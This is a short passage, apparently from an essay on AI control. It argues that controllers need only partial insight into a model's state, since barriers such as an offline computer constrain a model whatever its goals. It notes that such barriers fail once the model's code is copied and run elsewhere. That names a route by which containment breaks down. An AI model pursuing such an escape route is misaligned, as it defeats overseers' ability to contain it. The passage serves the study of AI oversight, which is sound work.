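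Controllers do not always have to solve this problem in full. According to Gopinath, they need to estimate enough of the state to support the interventions they have to make. Some barriers work whatever is behind them, so Verma's claim in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see is too strong as a general rule. A computer with no network connection keeps a model away from the payroll system whatever the model's goals. But if somebody copies the model's code from that computer and runs it elsewhere, the barrier no longer helps, and safety depends on whether anyone can tell good code from bad.
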